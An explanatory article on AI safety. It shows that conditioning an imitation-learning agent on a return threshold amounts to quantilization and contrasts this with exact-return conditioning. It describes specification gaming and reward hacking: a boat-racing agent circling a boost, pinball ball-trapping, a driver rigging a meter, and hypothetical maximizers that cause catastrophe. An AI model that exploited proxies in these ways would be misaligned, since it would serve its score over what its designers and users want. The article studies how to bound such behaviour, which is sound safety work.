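# Conditioning on an exact return versus a return threshold as a form of quantilization

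## Recorded behavior, returns and two ways to ask for a good result

Return conditioning is a machine learning technique for getting better-than-average behavior from an agent that learned by imitation. The agent trains on recordings of earlier behavior, each with a score. An operator then names a score, and the agent acts as it would if it were producing a recording with that score. An operator who names 8 may want behavior like the recordings that scored exactly 8, or like those that scored 8 or more. Under certain conditions, the second interpretation is equivalent to quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as a safer alternative to agents that maximize. When high scores are rare, the two interpretations can lead to very different behavior, so the choice between them matters if return conditioning is meant to keep an agent from pursuing its score too hard.

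### What the recordings contain

A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards recorded in one episode. Its return is the sum of those rewards. For example, suppose a taxi driver logs every shift. A state is a place and an hour, an action is a choice such as waiting at the airport or driving around the city center, and a reward is a fare. The log of one shift is a trajectory, and the total fares from that shift are its return.

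The shifts in the log are drawn from a probability distribution. The driver's habits, the traffic and the passengers make some shifts common and others rare. This distribution over trajectories, from which the training data came, is called the demonstration distribution, or D. A log of 100 shifts is a sample from D and will probably miss a kind of shift that happens once in a thousand.

Both readings of the request rest on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another holds. To compute it, divide the probability that both hold by the probability of the condition:

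P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

Suppose that 30 of the driver's 100 shifts began at the airport. Suppose also that 20 shifts brought in at least $300, and that 12 of those 20 began at the airport. The share of airport starts is then 30% over the whole log and 60% among the shifts that earned at least $300. Now restrict the log further, to shifts that brought in exactly $300. There are four, and one of them began at the airport, which makes 25%. A novice who copies the "at least $300" shifts will go to the airport twice as often as the driver usually does, and a novice who copies the "exactly $300" shifts will go slightly less often than usual. (Four shifts are thin evidence for anything, a difficulty that exact requests run into often.)

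### A policy that takes a return as an input

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A return-conditioned policy also takes the return to aim for as an input. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes the general training method. At each step of each recorded trajectory, the model receives the state s and the whole trajectory's return R, and it outputs a probability for every available action. Training makes the recorded action a more probable by minimizing the sum of −log π(a | s, R) over the data, where π is the policy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, π(a | s, R) converges to the fraction of times the recorded agent chose a when it was in state s on a trajectory with return R.

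After training, the operator supplies a target return in place of the recorded one. The best-known system of this kind is the Decision Transformer of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021). Each reward is usually subtracted from the target as it arrives, so the policy always receives the amount still to be earned.

Part of the method's appeal is that it can also learn from bad episodes, which ordinary imitation would copy along with the good ones. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) started from the observation that a mediocre episode is good supervision for a mediocre policy, as long as the label records how mediocre it was. The model can therefore learn from the driver's slow Tuesdays without reproducing them whenever someone asks for a good day. However, the label cannot make up for behavior missing from the recordings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a target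 far above any return in the data as a request to extrapolate, and the training objective does not constrain what the policy does for such a target.

### Exactly r, or at least r

Write τ (the Greek letter tau) for a trajectory, R for its return and r for the target return, the number that the operator names. Exact-return conditioning restricts D to trajectories whose return equals the target, which gives the distribution

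D(τ | R = r).

Threshold conditioning restricts D to trajectories whose return is at least the target:

D(τ | R ≥ r).

In both cases, conditioning can only discard trajectories and rescale the probabilities of those that remain. A trajectory with zero probability under D therefore still has zero probability after conditioning, whatever return or threshold the operator chooses. This is true of the distributions as defined, but a trained network that approximates one of them may give such a trajectory positive probability.

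The two requests differ in whether overshooting the target counts as a failure. If the target is 8 and the agent earns 12, it has satisfied the threshold request and failed the exact one. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) calls the match between requested and achieved return a fundamental property that researchers often overlook, and proposes a training method to tighten it. Tightening the match makes sense if the operator meant "exactly", but if the operator meant "at least", overshooting is a problem only if something is wrong with how the agent did it.

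Researchers have tended to treat conditioning on an exact return and conditioning on a return threshold as closely related. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) groups many methods under one description: "learn to act as you would have, given that you eventually succeed." These methods include fine-tuning a language model on its own best answers and training return-conditioned agents. Success is defined as a yes-or-no event. For tasks with a graded score, a common choice is to declare success when the return exceeds a threshold. Russo remarks that this is reminiscent of Decision Transformers, which condition on the return equaling a given value. The two approaches are similar enough for many purposes. If returns become rarer quickly and smoothly above r, most trajectories that score at least r score only a little more, and the two conditional distributions will often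 look alike. The distributions differ when a few trajectories score far above the rest, and a safety-minded designer has most reason to worry about those trajectories.

### What mild optimization is meant to prevent

The worry concerns proxies, which are measured scores that stand in for what the designer wants and may differ from it. A taxi driver's takings are a proxy for good taxi driving, but the driver can raise them by overcharging tourists. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal well enough without pushing its measured score as high as possible. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives the example of an AI that is told to paint one car pink, does so and stops.

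A modest goal is not enough to produce this behavior. A research agenda that Taylor (2016) wrote with three colleagues describes a hypothetical system told to make only 1,000 paperclips. The system uses every resource it can reach to make sure that there are 1,000 and that its sensors have not miscounted. The designer wanted the system to "not try so hard", as the agenda puts it.

Optimizing hard for a proxy can be dangerous even when the proxy is nearly right. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a text generator has three possible outputs. Two are common, with probability 0.49 each, and the third is a rare "hack" with probability 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while the proxy scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone who checked the proxy against ordinary outputs would be satisfied with it, since it ranks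 the two common outputs correctly and correlates positively with acceptability over the whole distribution. But an optimizer that takes the top score picks the hack every time, which scores 0.02 higher on the proxy than the best common output and is 0.5 less acceptable.

In the simplest model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), the world has finitely many states, and training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values on at most a given fraction of them. The paper proves that if humans regard no state as perfect, a guarantee loose enough to allow disagreement about even one state also allows a catastrophic agent, one that drives human value to its minimum as its optimizing power grows. Its example is a railroad junction with two switches and so four settings. The agent agrees with the humans about three settings but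 gives its highest value to the fourth, in which the trains collide. The theorem proves that such an agent can satisfy the guarantee, but it does not establish how likely training is to produce one, so it is far from a forecast. Recordings might help because a log of how human dispatchers set the switches would contain very few collisions, and an agent confined to that log would seldom have one to copy.

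A related result suggests that strength of optimization is the variable that matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents whose objective depends only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a misspecified objective causes a catastrophe, while random or simple behavior is safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also yields valuable outcomes. Taylor's agenda had already noted that many AI systems at the time were mild optimizers only because they were weak, and that designers could rely on this less and less as systems improved. A capable agent would therefore have to be mild for some other reason.

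### Maximizer, satisficer, quantilizer

Maximizers, satisficers and quantilizers all choose among options ranked by a utility function, which gives each option a numerical score for how good it is. A maximizer takes the option with the highest score. A satisficer accepts any option that scores above a threshold, and has no base distribution for judging which of those options are normal. A quantilizer draws at random from the top share of a trusted base distribution, ranked by the utility function.

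The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested building satisficers to get mild behavior, but a satisficer's threshold rules out only poor plans, not extreme ones. In an example from Taylor's agenda, a clever system must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as physics permits, which would meet the threshold. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. According to Arbital, an agent able to modify itself could also satisfice by turning itself into a maximizer, since the maximizer's plans would meet the threshold too. A satisficer won't necessarily behave badly, since it will take an easy plan if it finds one first, but its definition leaves that to the order of search.

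A satisficer leaves open which good-enough action it takes, and the quantilizer's base distribution is meant to settle this. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's proposal, suggests a base that weights the agent's available actions by how likely a human would be to perform them. A bizarre plan has a tiny weight in such a base, so it is unlikely to be selected even if it scores very well. Taylor's agenda describes the main problem with quantilizers as finding a suitable base, one where a random draw is safe and a random draw from the top 1% is likely to get the job done.

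Recorded behavior is a natural candidate for the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes quantilization as ranking demonstrations by proxy reward and imitating those in the top share. Here, D is the base distribution and the return is the utility function. Whether D deserves trust depends on the people or programs that produced the recordings, and cannot be established by any method of conditioning.

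### Twenty trajectories

A small example will serve for comparing the two requests. Let D consist of 20 equally likely trajectories with the following returns.

| Return | Number of trajectories | Probability under D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.05 |

Half of the recorded episodes had a return of 0. The average return is 4.4, and about a third of that comes from a single trajectory that scored 30. Someone who has looked at the data and wants a good result might reasonably ask for 8, which is well above average and which the recorded agent achieved more than once.

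The return of 30 may come from someone finding a much better way to do the task, in which case an agent that ignored it would throw away the most valuable recording in the set. Or it may come from exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Carey collects examples of such exploits. An agent learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling endlessly to hit one boost, and never finished the race. In Video Pinball, an agent can trap the ball between two bumpers and nudge the table to keep it bouncing there indefinitely, piling up points without playing the game as its designer intended. Both exploits score as well as excellent play, so an agent that sees only returns cannot tell which kind of trajectory earned the 30.

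A maximizer restricted to these recordings would always choose the trajectory with a return of 30. A satisficer with a threshold of 8 could choose any of the top five trajectories, including that one, and its definition doesn't determine how often it chooses each.

Everyday usage favors reading a request for 8 as "at least 8". A taxi owner who asks for a $300 day will not complain about $310, and by the same reasoning the trajectory that scored 9 should be selected. But if a driver brought in $1,100, the owner would want to know how before telling the other drivers to do the same. Threshold conditioning at 8 selects both the trajectory that scored 9 and the one that scored 30. Exact-return conditioning at 8 excludes both, which leaves the agent with three trajectories to imitate.

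## Why a return threshold gives a quantilizer

Conditioning on a return threshold of 8 leaves five of the twenty trajectories, all equally likely. A quantilizer that samples from the top quarter of the same twenty trajectories, ranked by return, picks from the same five with the same probabilities. This equivalence holds for any demonstration distribution and any threshold that some trajectory reaches with positive probability. Everything Taylor proved about quantilizers therefore applies to threshold conditioning too.

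### Taylor's definition

The *Quantilization* topic page on the discussion forum LessWrong dates Taylor's first post on the idea to September 2015. Her definition ranks the actions available to an agent in a single choice from highest to lowest expected utility. The top share is the set of actions, starting from the highest, whose probabilities under the base distribution add up to a chosen fraction q. A q-quantilizer draws one action at random from the top share, giving each action its base probability divided by q so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

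With q = 1, the agent samples from the base distribution, which is imitation. As q goes to 0, the agent approaches a maximizer that considers only actions with positive base probability.

The definition needs a rule for ties, because a group of equally good actions may straddle the boundary of the top share. Under Taylor's 2015 rule, actions better than the tied group get their base probability divided by q, and actions worse than it get nothing. The tied actions share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. For the top 20% of the twenty trajectories, the two that scored 30 and 9 get 0.05/0.2 = 0.25 each. The three that scored 8 share the other half of the probability, so each gets one sixth. According to Carey, Taylor's later paper lets tied actions be ranked in any order. Two of the three trajectories that scored 8 would then get 0.25 each, and the third would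 get nothing.

### The identity

To apply the definition to recorded behavior, let the options be whole trajectories, let D be the base distribution and rank the trajectories by return. Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability, gives

D(τ | R ≥ r) = D(τ) × P(R ≥ r | τ) / P(R ≥ r).

Each trajectory has one fixed return, so the factor P(R ≥ r | τ) is 1 if the trajectory reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The denominator is the probability under D of a return of at least r. Call it q. Then

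D(τ | R ≥ r) = D(τ)/q if R(τ) ≥ r, and 0 otherwise.

Conditioning on a return of at least r gives a q-quantilizer. The trajectories that reach r are the highest-ranked ones, their base probabilities add up to exactly q, and conditioning divides each of those probabilities by q. Ties cause no trouble because trajectories with equal returns either all reach r or all fall short of it.

In the running example with r = 8, five trajectories of probability 0.05 reach the threshold, so q = 0.25. Conditioning on the threshold raises the probability of each to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The mean return is then (8 + 8 + 8 + 9 + 30)/5 = 12.6, compared with 4.4 across all recordings. The trajectory with a return of 30 contributes 6 of the 12.6.

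*Scalable Soft Optimization* (Kolb, 2025), a research proposal, derives the identity in the same way and calls threshold conditioning a slightly restrictive version of quantilization. It is restrictive because some quantilizers correspond to no threshold, although every threshold gives a quantilizer. In the example, no threshold selects exactly the top 20% of the recordings, because a threshold of 8 selects 25% and anything slightly higher selects 10%.

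With scored recordings, the idealized quantilizer is easy to implement by discarding the recordings below the threshold and drawing from the rest, although LessWrong's topic page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### A limit on every trajectory and every cost

Write Q for the distribution that threshold conditioning produces. Every trajectory has either Q(τ) = D(τ)/q or Q(τ) = 0, so

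Q(τ) ≤ D(τ)/q.

No trajectory becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. This factor of 1/q is the amplification cap, which is 4 in the example. The same cap applies to any kind of behavior, because a behavior's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that contain it. If the taxi driver runs a red light on 1% of shifts, a novice who draws from the top quarter of shifts will run one on at most 4%, however much it earns.

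The limit on probabilities leads to a limit on harm. Let c(τ) be the cost of a trajectory, meaning everything bad about it that the return leaves out, and suppose that c is never negative. The expected cost under Q is

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(τ) c(τ) ≤ Σ (D(τ)/q) c(τ) = E_D[c]/q.

The inequality comes from multiplying both sides of the cap by c(τ) for each trajectory. Costs must not be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. MIRI states that drawing from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

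The bound holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designer doesn't have to know what the costs are. This is the bound's main advantage, because a designer who could list everything the return omits would include it in the return.

The expected cost reaches the bound only when all the damage comes from trajectories that the threshold selects. Suppose that the trajectory that scored 30 does damage worth 100 and the others do none. The expected cost is then 5 under D and 20 under Q, four times as much, which is the bound. If only trajectories that scored 0 do damage, threshold conditioning at 8 removes it. A designer who fears that high scores come from exploits has to take the first case seriously.

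Taylor also proved the converse, that any agent that satisfies the cost bound for every cost function must respect the cap on every trajectory. Suppose an agent gives some trajectory τ* a probability greater than D(τ*)/q. Choose a cost function that is 1/D(τ*) for τ* and zero for every other trajectory. The expected cost under D is 1. The agent's expected cost is its probability of τ* divided by D(τ*), which is more than 1/q, so the agent breaks the bound.

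The random draw is therefore essential. An agent that always repeated the trajectory that scored 9, even though it passed up the 30, would make that one trajectory 20 times as likely as it was under D, and would multiply the expected harm from any hidden fault in it by 20. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the advantage of quantilization is that a designer can specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it. Carey makes a related point about agents that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. When there is a continuum of actions, each has probability zero under D, and such an agent's possible loss is unbounded.

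### The highest return under a given cap

A cap alone is easy to satisfy, since an agent that copies D amplifies nothing. Taylor proved that no distribution under the same cap has higher expected utility than the quantilizer. Her argument is that if no option τ may have probability above D(τ)/q, an agent does best by giving the best options that much probability and the others none.

For a return threshold, the proof fits in a few lines. Let P be any distribution with P(τ) ≤ D(τ)/q for every trajectory. Where the return is at least r, Q is at the limit, so Q(τ) − P(τ) is zero or positive. Where the return is below r, Q is zero, so Q(τ) − P(τ) is zero or negative. In both cases

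(Q(τ) − P(τ)) × (R(τ) − r) ≥ 0.

Summing this over all trajectories gives E_Q[R] ≥ E_P[R], because P and Q both sum to 1 and the terms with r cancel. In the example, a cap of 4 limits each trajectory to a probability of 0.2, so the five best trajectories use up all the probability. An agent with a mean return above 12.6 must give some trajectory a probability above 0.2.

Any agent that never scores below r must make at least one trajectory at least 1/q times as likely as it is under D. All its probability is on trajectories that together have probability q under D, so if it multiplied each of their probabilities by less than 1/q, the total would be less than 1. Threshold conditioning multiplies each of them by exactly 1/q, so it keeps the largest increase as small as possible for such an agent.

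*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves a more general version with Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest amplification factor. A policy that produces only outputs from a set with reference probability m has a Rényi divergence of at least log(1/m).

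This helps address a problem with satisficers, whose definition doesn't specify how often they pick each good-enough option. Among satisficers with a threshold of 8, the one with the lowest amplification cap picks each of the five good trajectories in proportion to its probability under D, as threshold conditioning does.

### What the guarantee assumes

The bound is a multiple of the expected cost under D, so it guarantees little when that cost is high. If the recorded drivers often hit cyclists, a novice under a cap of 4 could hit them up to four times as often.

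Carey states the assumption in a form that allows a calculation. Split the true value of a trajectory into its return and a hidden part that the return leaves out. Demonstrations are k-adequate if the hidden part averages no worse than −k under D. The teacher may leave a requirement out of the score, but must then show it in the demonstrations. If the hidden part is never positive, the cost bound gives

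expected true value under Q ≥ E_Q[R] − k/q.

In *Another view of quantilizers*, from January 2016, Taylor assumes that the utility function does not overestimate the true objective by much on average over the base distribution. The agent plans for the worst objective consistent with this assumption. Its best strategy is a quantilizer for some q, or doing nothing if that quantilizer cannot guarantee a positive result.

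The other assumption is that hidden costs are never negative, so the hidden part can only subtract from the return. Without this assumption, hidden benefits could offset hidden costs in the average under D, making the average look harmless even if a few trajectories were terrible. Costs that break the guarantee in this way affect whether an agent should leave out the highest returns.

### Naming the return or naming the share

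An operator can specify a quantilizer over recordings by naming either r or q. If the operator names r, the data determine q, which is the fraction of D that reaches r. If the operator names q, the data determine r, which is the return that marks off the top share. (Kolb labels the quantilizer by the fraction of returns below the threshold, so the top share is 1 minus that number.)

The table gives the result of every possible threshold in the running example. The last column applies if the trajectory that scored 30 exploited a flaw in the scoring and is really worth nothing, while the other returns are accurate. The average hidden cost under D is then 0.05 × 30 = 1.5.

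| Target return r | Top share q | Amplification cap | Mean return | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or less | 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Above 0, up to 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.8 | 5.8 |
| Above 5, up to 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 12.6 | 6.6 |
| Above 8, up to 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 19.5 | 4.5 |
| Above 9, up to 30 | 0.05 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

As the threshold increases, the mean return keeps rising, but the mean true value rises only until r = 8 and then falls to zero. An operator who watches only the returns can't tell when the threshold has passed its best setting. *Embedded Agency* warns of this pattern, describing the quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

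The true values in the table are also the lowest that the guarantee allows for k = 1.5, because each of these thresholds selects the trajectory that has all the hidden cost. The best threshold depends on k. If the hidden cost averaged less than 1.05 under D, always choosing the 30 would give the best guarantee. If it averaged more than 4.4, no threshold could guarantee a positive result, and the agent in Taylor's 2016 post would do nothing.

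An operator who names r without knowing the distribution of returns can't tell what the cap is. A small increase in the request, from 8 to 8.5, raises the cap from 4 to 10. A request for 31 selects no trajectories, which leaves the conditional distribution undefined. The cap also changes with the data. If the data included ten more episodes that all scored 0, a request for 8 would select 5 trajectories out of 30, with a cap of 6. An operator who had named a top share of 0.25 would still have a cap of 4, but the share would now include some of the trajectories that scored 5. Naming q is therefore better for an operator who cares most about limiting amplification, and naming r for one who needs a certain score.

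Some robotics researchers already specify what share of the trajectories to imitate. *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) sorts training trajectories into four quality bins, so that roughly the best quarter share the top label. A policy that reproduced the trajectories with that label exactly would have a cap of about 4. The bins were meant to stabilize training rather than improve safety, since a shared label gives the policy many examples of what the operator requests, while a precise score may have only a few. On a task called Square, policies with these labels worked faster at every training iteration than policies with a fixed numerical target. With four bins, they also succeeded more often from iteration 1 onward. Adding more bins made the policies slightly faster but lowered task success by increasing amounts.

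### Two conditions behind the identity

The derivation ranked trajectories by their achieved return, whereas Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, which averages over possible outcomes. If a driver bets the day's takings on a horse and wins, the shift has a high return and passes the threshold, even though the bet's expected result made it a poor choice.

The derivation also assumed that the agent draws a whole trajectory at once. A real agent chooses only its own actions, one step at a time, and the environment determines the rest. A novice driver can copy the decision to wait at the airport but can't control whether a passenger there wants a two-hour ride.

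Neither condition causes trouble if the agent's actions fully determine what happens, and Kolb states the identity for that case. The two settings are easy to conflate, as Carey's experiments show. In the theory behind them, the options are policies, but the training procedure ranks individual recorded episodes by their returns. When chance events affect the return, an agent that picks actions by conditioning on a threshold will usually not reproduce the distribution Q, and the cap of 1/q may no longer hold for what it does.

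## What an exact return selects instead

An agent that conditions on a return of exactly 8 has three of the twenty trajectories to choose from, and it picks each of them a third of the time. Bayes' rule gives the general form, as it did for the threshold. Write p for the probability under D of a return equal to r. Then

D(τ | R = r) = D(τ)/p if R(τ) = r, and 0 otherwise.

Conditioning on an exact return keeps only the part of D with that return and multiplies every probability in it by 1/p, which is the exact request's amplification cap. In the example p is 0.15, so the cap is 6.67.

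### A higher cap at the same target

Every trajectory that scores exactly r also scores at least r, so p is at most q. Replacing q with p in the cost bound gives an expected cost of at most E_D[c]/p. At the same target, the exact request therefore never has a better worst-case guarantee than the threshold request. The two guarantees are equal only when returns above r have probability zero.

| Target return r | Exact share p | Cap, exactly r | Mean return, exactly r | Cap, at least r | Mean return, at least r |
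|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 6.67 | 8 | 4 | 12.6 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 20 | 9 | 10 | 19.5 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

Suppose one of the three trajectories that scored 8 does damage worth 100 and the others do none. The expected damage is 5 under D, 20 for an agent asked for at least 8, and 33.3 for an agent asked for exactly 8. If the trajectory that scored 30 does the damage instead, the expected damage is 0 for the exact request and still 20 for the threshold request. A designer who distrusts the highest scores may therefore prefer the exact request, but the cap has to hold for every cost function, including those where a trajectory that scored 8 does the damage.

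Conditioning on an exact return r is also a form of quantilization, with a utility function that measures how close a trajectory's return is to r. When trajectories are ranked by this utility, the top share p consists of those whose return equals r. Taylor's results therefore apply, but they concern closeness to r, not a high return. Russo proves that imitating successful trajectories never lowers the probability of success. This guarantee still holds when success means a return of exactly r, but it doesn't ensure a high return either. For example, requesting a return of exactly 0 raises the probability of a 0 from one half to 1 and lowers the mean return from 4.4 to 0.

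### What the same cap could buy

Comparing the two requests at the same target is a little unfair to the exact one, because its cap is higher. An operator willing to accept a cap of 6.67 could also use a quantilizer with a top share of 0.15. No threshold gives that share, because the trajectories that scored 30 and 9 fill only 0.10 of it, and the remaining 0.05 must come from the three tied at 8. Under Taylor's 2015 tie rule, for which *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a closed formula, the top two trajectories get a probability of one third each, and the three that scored 8 share the remaining third. The mean return is (30 + 9 + 8)/3 = 15.67, almost twice the 8 that the exact request gives under the same cap. The exact request could not have done better than the quantilizer, because Taylor proved that no distribution under the same cap can. Nearly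 all of the gain comes from the trajectory that scored 30, which this quantilizer picks a third of the time and the exact request never picks.

### One network, both requests

A single network can learn both kinds of request. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained a policy whose input included a number and a relation (less than, equal to, or more than). Their first test was a one-step choice among six arms, where arm 1 always gives a return of 1, arm 2 a return of 2, and so on. The trained policy put most of its probability on the matching arm when asked for an exact return, and mostly chose arm 6 when asked for more than a given return.

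If the six arms were equally common in the data, conditioning on "more than 3" would select arms 4, 5 and 6 a third of the time each. But the data were uneven. The network learned from its 100 most recent episodes, and the experimenters had requested more than some return throughout training, so they suspect that high returns came to dominate the data. A threshold request reproduces the proportions of D above the cut-off, so its results change when those proportions change. The result of requesting exactly 3 doesn't change, because only arm 3 ever pays 3. In a second test, balancing a pole on a cart, the system kept all its episodes, and a request for more than a given return usually produced a return only slightly above it.

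### Returns on a continuous scale

Several of the twenty trajectories share a return, which makes an exact request easy to define. If returns vary continuously, like the distance a robot covers, every exact return has probability zero and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. We can instead use a probability density, a function f for which the probability of a return in a narrow band of width w around r is about f(r) × w. If the density is well-behaved, the distribution conditioned on this band approaches a limit as w shrinks to zero, and conditioning on "exactly r" means using that limit.

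The cap has no such limit. A band of width w has a cap of about 1/(f(r) × w), which grows without bound as w shrinks. Suppose a taxi driver's takings follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $100, so the probability of earning at least r dollars is e^(−r/100). A request for at least $300 selects about 5% of shifts and has a cap of 20. A band $10 wide around $300 has a cap of about 200, and a band $1 wide has a cap of about 2,000. A request for exactly $300 has no finite cap on trajectories.

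Practical systems often condition on a band of returns rather than an exact value. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one model to play 41 Atari games and rounded returns into bins of width 1 between −20 and 100. Requesting one of these returns selects its whole bin, so the cap is one over the bin's probability.

The upper and lower edges of a band can be chosen separately. In the running example, a band from 8 to 9 contains four trajectories, so its cap is 5 and its mean return is 8.25. Raising the upper edge lowers the cap further, and once that edge passes 30, the band becomes a threshold request. Lowering the bottom edge also reduces the cap, but it includes worse trajectories. A band from 5 to 11 contains nine trajectories, so its cap is 2.22, which is lower than the cap for a threshold of 8, but its mean return is only 6.44.

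### The formula for a single action

A trained policy chooses actions one at a time, so its designer also needs to know what an exact request does to each action. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the answer for continuous returns. Let x be the history so far and β(a | x) the probability that the recorded agent takes action a. The return-conditioned policy is

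β_r(a | x) = β(a | x) × f(r | x, a) / f(r | x).

The numerator is the density of the target return after action a, and the denominator is its density averaged over the actions the recorded agent might take. An action becomes more likely if it makes the target return more likely. The formula is undefined if f(r | x) is zero, for example when the target can't be reached from the current situation.

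If returns are discrete, probabilities replace the densities, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed. In the log of 100 taxi shifts, 30 began at the airport. The factor for starting there is (1/30)/(4/100) = 0.83 for exactly $300 and (12/30)/(20/100) = 2 for at least $300. Multiplying the airport's 30% share of all shifts by these factors gives the earlier shares of 25% and 60%.

With a threshold, the numerator is a probability and can't exceed 1, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, where q is the share of returns that meet the threshold in the current situation. Conditioning on an exact return uses a density instead, which has no upper limit, so it can strongly favor an action that reliably lands on the target, even a dishonest one. Suppose the driver with exponential takings rigs the meter on one shift in a thousand to show an amount between $299.50 and $300.50, with every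 amount in that range equally likely. Rigging the meter then has a density of 1 at $300, while ordinary shifts have a density of about 0.0005 there. Conditioning on exactly $300 raises the probability of rigging from 0.1% to about 67%, while conditioning on at least $300 raises it to only about 1%.

A rarer target also gives a weaker guarantee that the agent will achieve it. In nearly deterministic environments, both papers bound the gap between the requested return and the average return achieved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound contains 1/α, where α is a lower limit on the probability of the exact target from every starting state. The bound is useless if that probability is zero, as it is for continuous returns. Wachi and colleagues replace the probability with the density of the target at the start, so their bound covers continuous returns but not discrete ones.

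### A threshold is a mixture of exact requests

Every trajectory that reaches the threshold has some particular return, so the threshold distribution must be an average of exact slices. For discrete returns,

D(τ | R ≥ r) = Σ P(R = z | R ≥ r) × D(τ | R = z),

where the sum runs over every return z that is at least r and has positive probability. To prove it, take a trajectory with return z. Only the slice for z contains it, so the sum has one nonzero term. That term is (P(R = z)/q) × (D(τ)/P(R = z)) = D(τ)/q, which is the quantilizer's probability. For continuous returns, an integral over z replaces the sum and the weights are f(z)/q.

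In the example, the tail at 8 is a mixture of three slices, with weights of 0.6 on a return of 8, 0.2 on 9 and 0.2 on 30. Its mean return is 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.6, as before. The slices have caps of 6.67, 20 and 20, but the mixture has a cap of 4 because slices with higher caps get proportionally lower weights. The same is true when returns are continuous, where no single slice has a finite cap but the mixture has a cap of 1/q.

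A model that accepts only exact returns as targets can therefore act as a quantilizer without retraining. Before each episode, the user picks a random recording from those that scored at least r and gives the model that recording's return as its target. If the model accurately reproduces the distribution of recordings at each return, and its actions fully determine what happens, its episodes will follow the threshold distribution.

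An operator who wants to specify a top share q can draw a level at random between 1 − q and 1 and condition on the return at that level of the distribution. For a top share of 0.2, the levels run from 0.8 to 1. A quarter of the draws give a return of 30, a quarter give 9 and half give 8. Taylor's tie rule divides the probability the same way, so the method works even for shares that no threshold can produce.

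Researchers already draw target returns at random, but usually from other distributions. The derivation in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* changes only how often the agent requests each exact slice, multiplying the frequency of return z in the data by e^(z/β), where the constant β controls how strongly high returns are favored. With β = 5, the agent in the running example would request 30 about 90% of the time, making that trajectory 18 times as likely as it was under D. Lee and colleagues use a similar exponential weight, which grows by a factor of e for every 12 points of return. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) explains that this weight represents an assumption that behavior with a higher return is more likely to be expert. Replacing this weight with 1 for returns at or above r and 0 for returns below it would give a threshold request.

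*Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that random target returns worked better than a fixed target on tasks in which an agent searches a grid for a goal. The experimenters drew the target from a normal distribution before each episode, with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 5 on the smallest grid. They assume that a particular return biases the agent toward particular goal locations. One would expect this problem when conditioning on an exact return, which selects a single slice of the data. Their method was not a quantilizer, however, because the normal distribution was not the upper tail of the data.

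None of this helps if the target has little effect on the network's output. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* tested several variants of the Decision Transformer and found that the requested return had only a marginal influence on their decisions. Drawing targets from the tail for such a model would leave it close to ordinary imitation. The network in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* multiplies its internal signals by a representation of the target, so that the target is likely to affect its output, and this design produced substantially better results.

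### The tail for the actual starting situation

An agent can't choose its starting state, and the returns it can achieve may depend on that state. Suppose ten of the twenty trajectories began on a weekday and ten on a weekend.

| Return | Weekday trajectories | Weekend trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 |

Drawing a target from the combined tail gives 9 or 30 40% of the time. No weekday recording has either return, so on a weekday the exact distribution is undefined and the model has to extrapolate. On a weekend, the draw gives 30 too rarely, 20% of the time instead of the 25% in the weekend tail. The weekday problem remains even if the return is rare rather than absent. If one weekday shift in 10,000 had scored 30, the combined draw would make such shifts 2,000 times as likely on weekdays.

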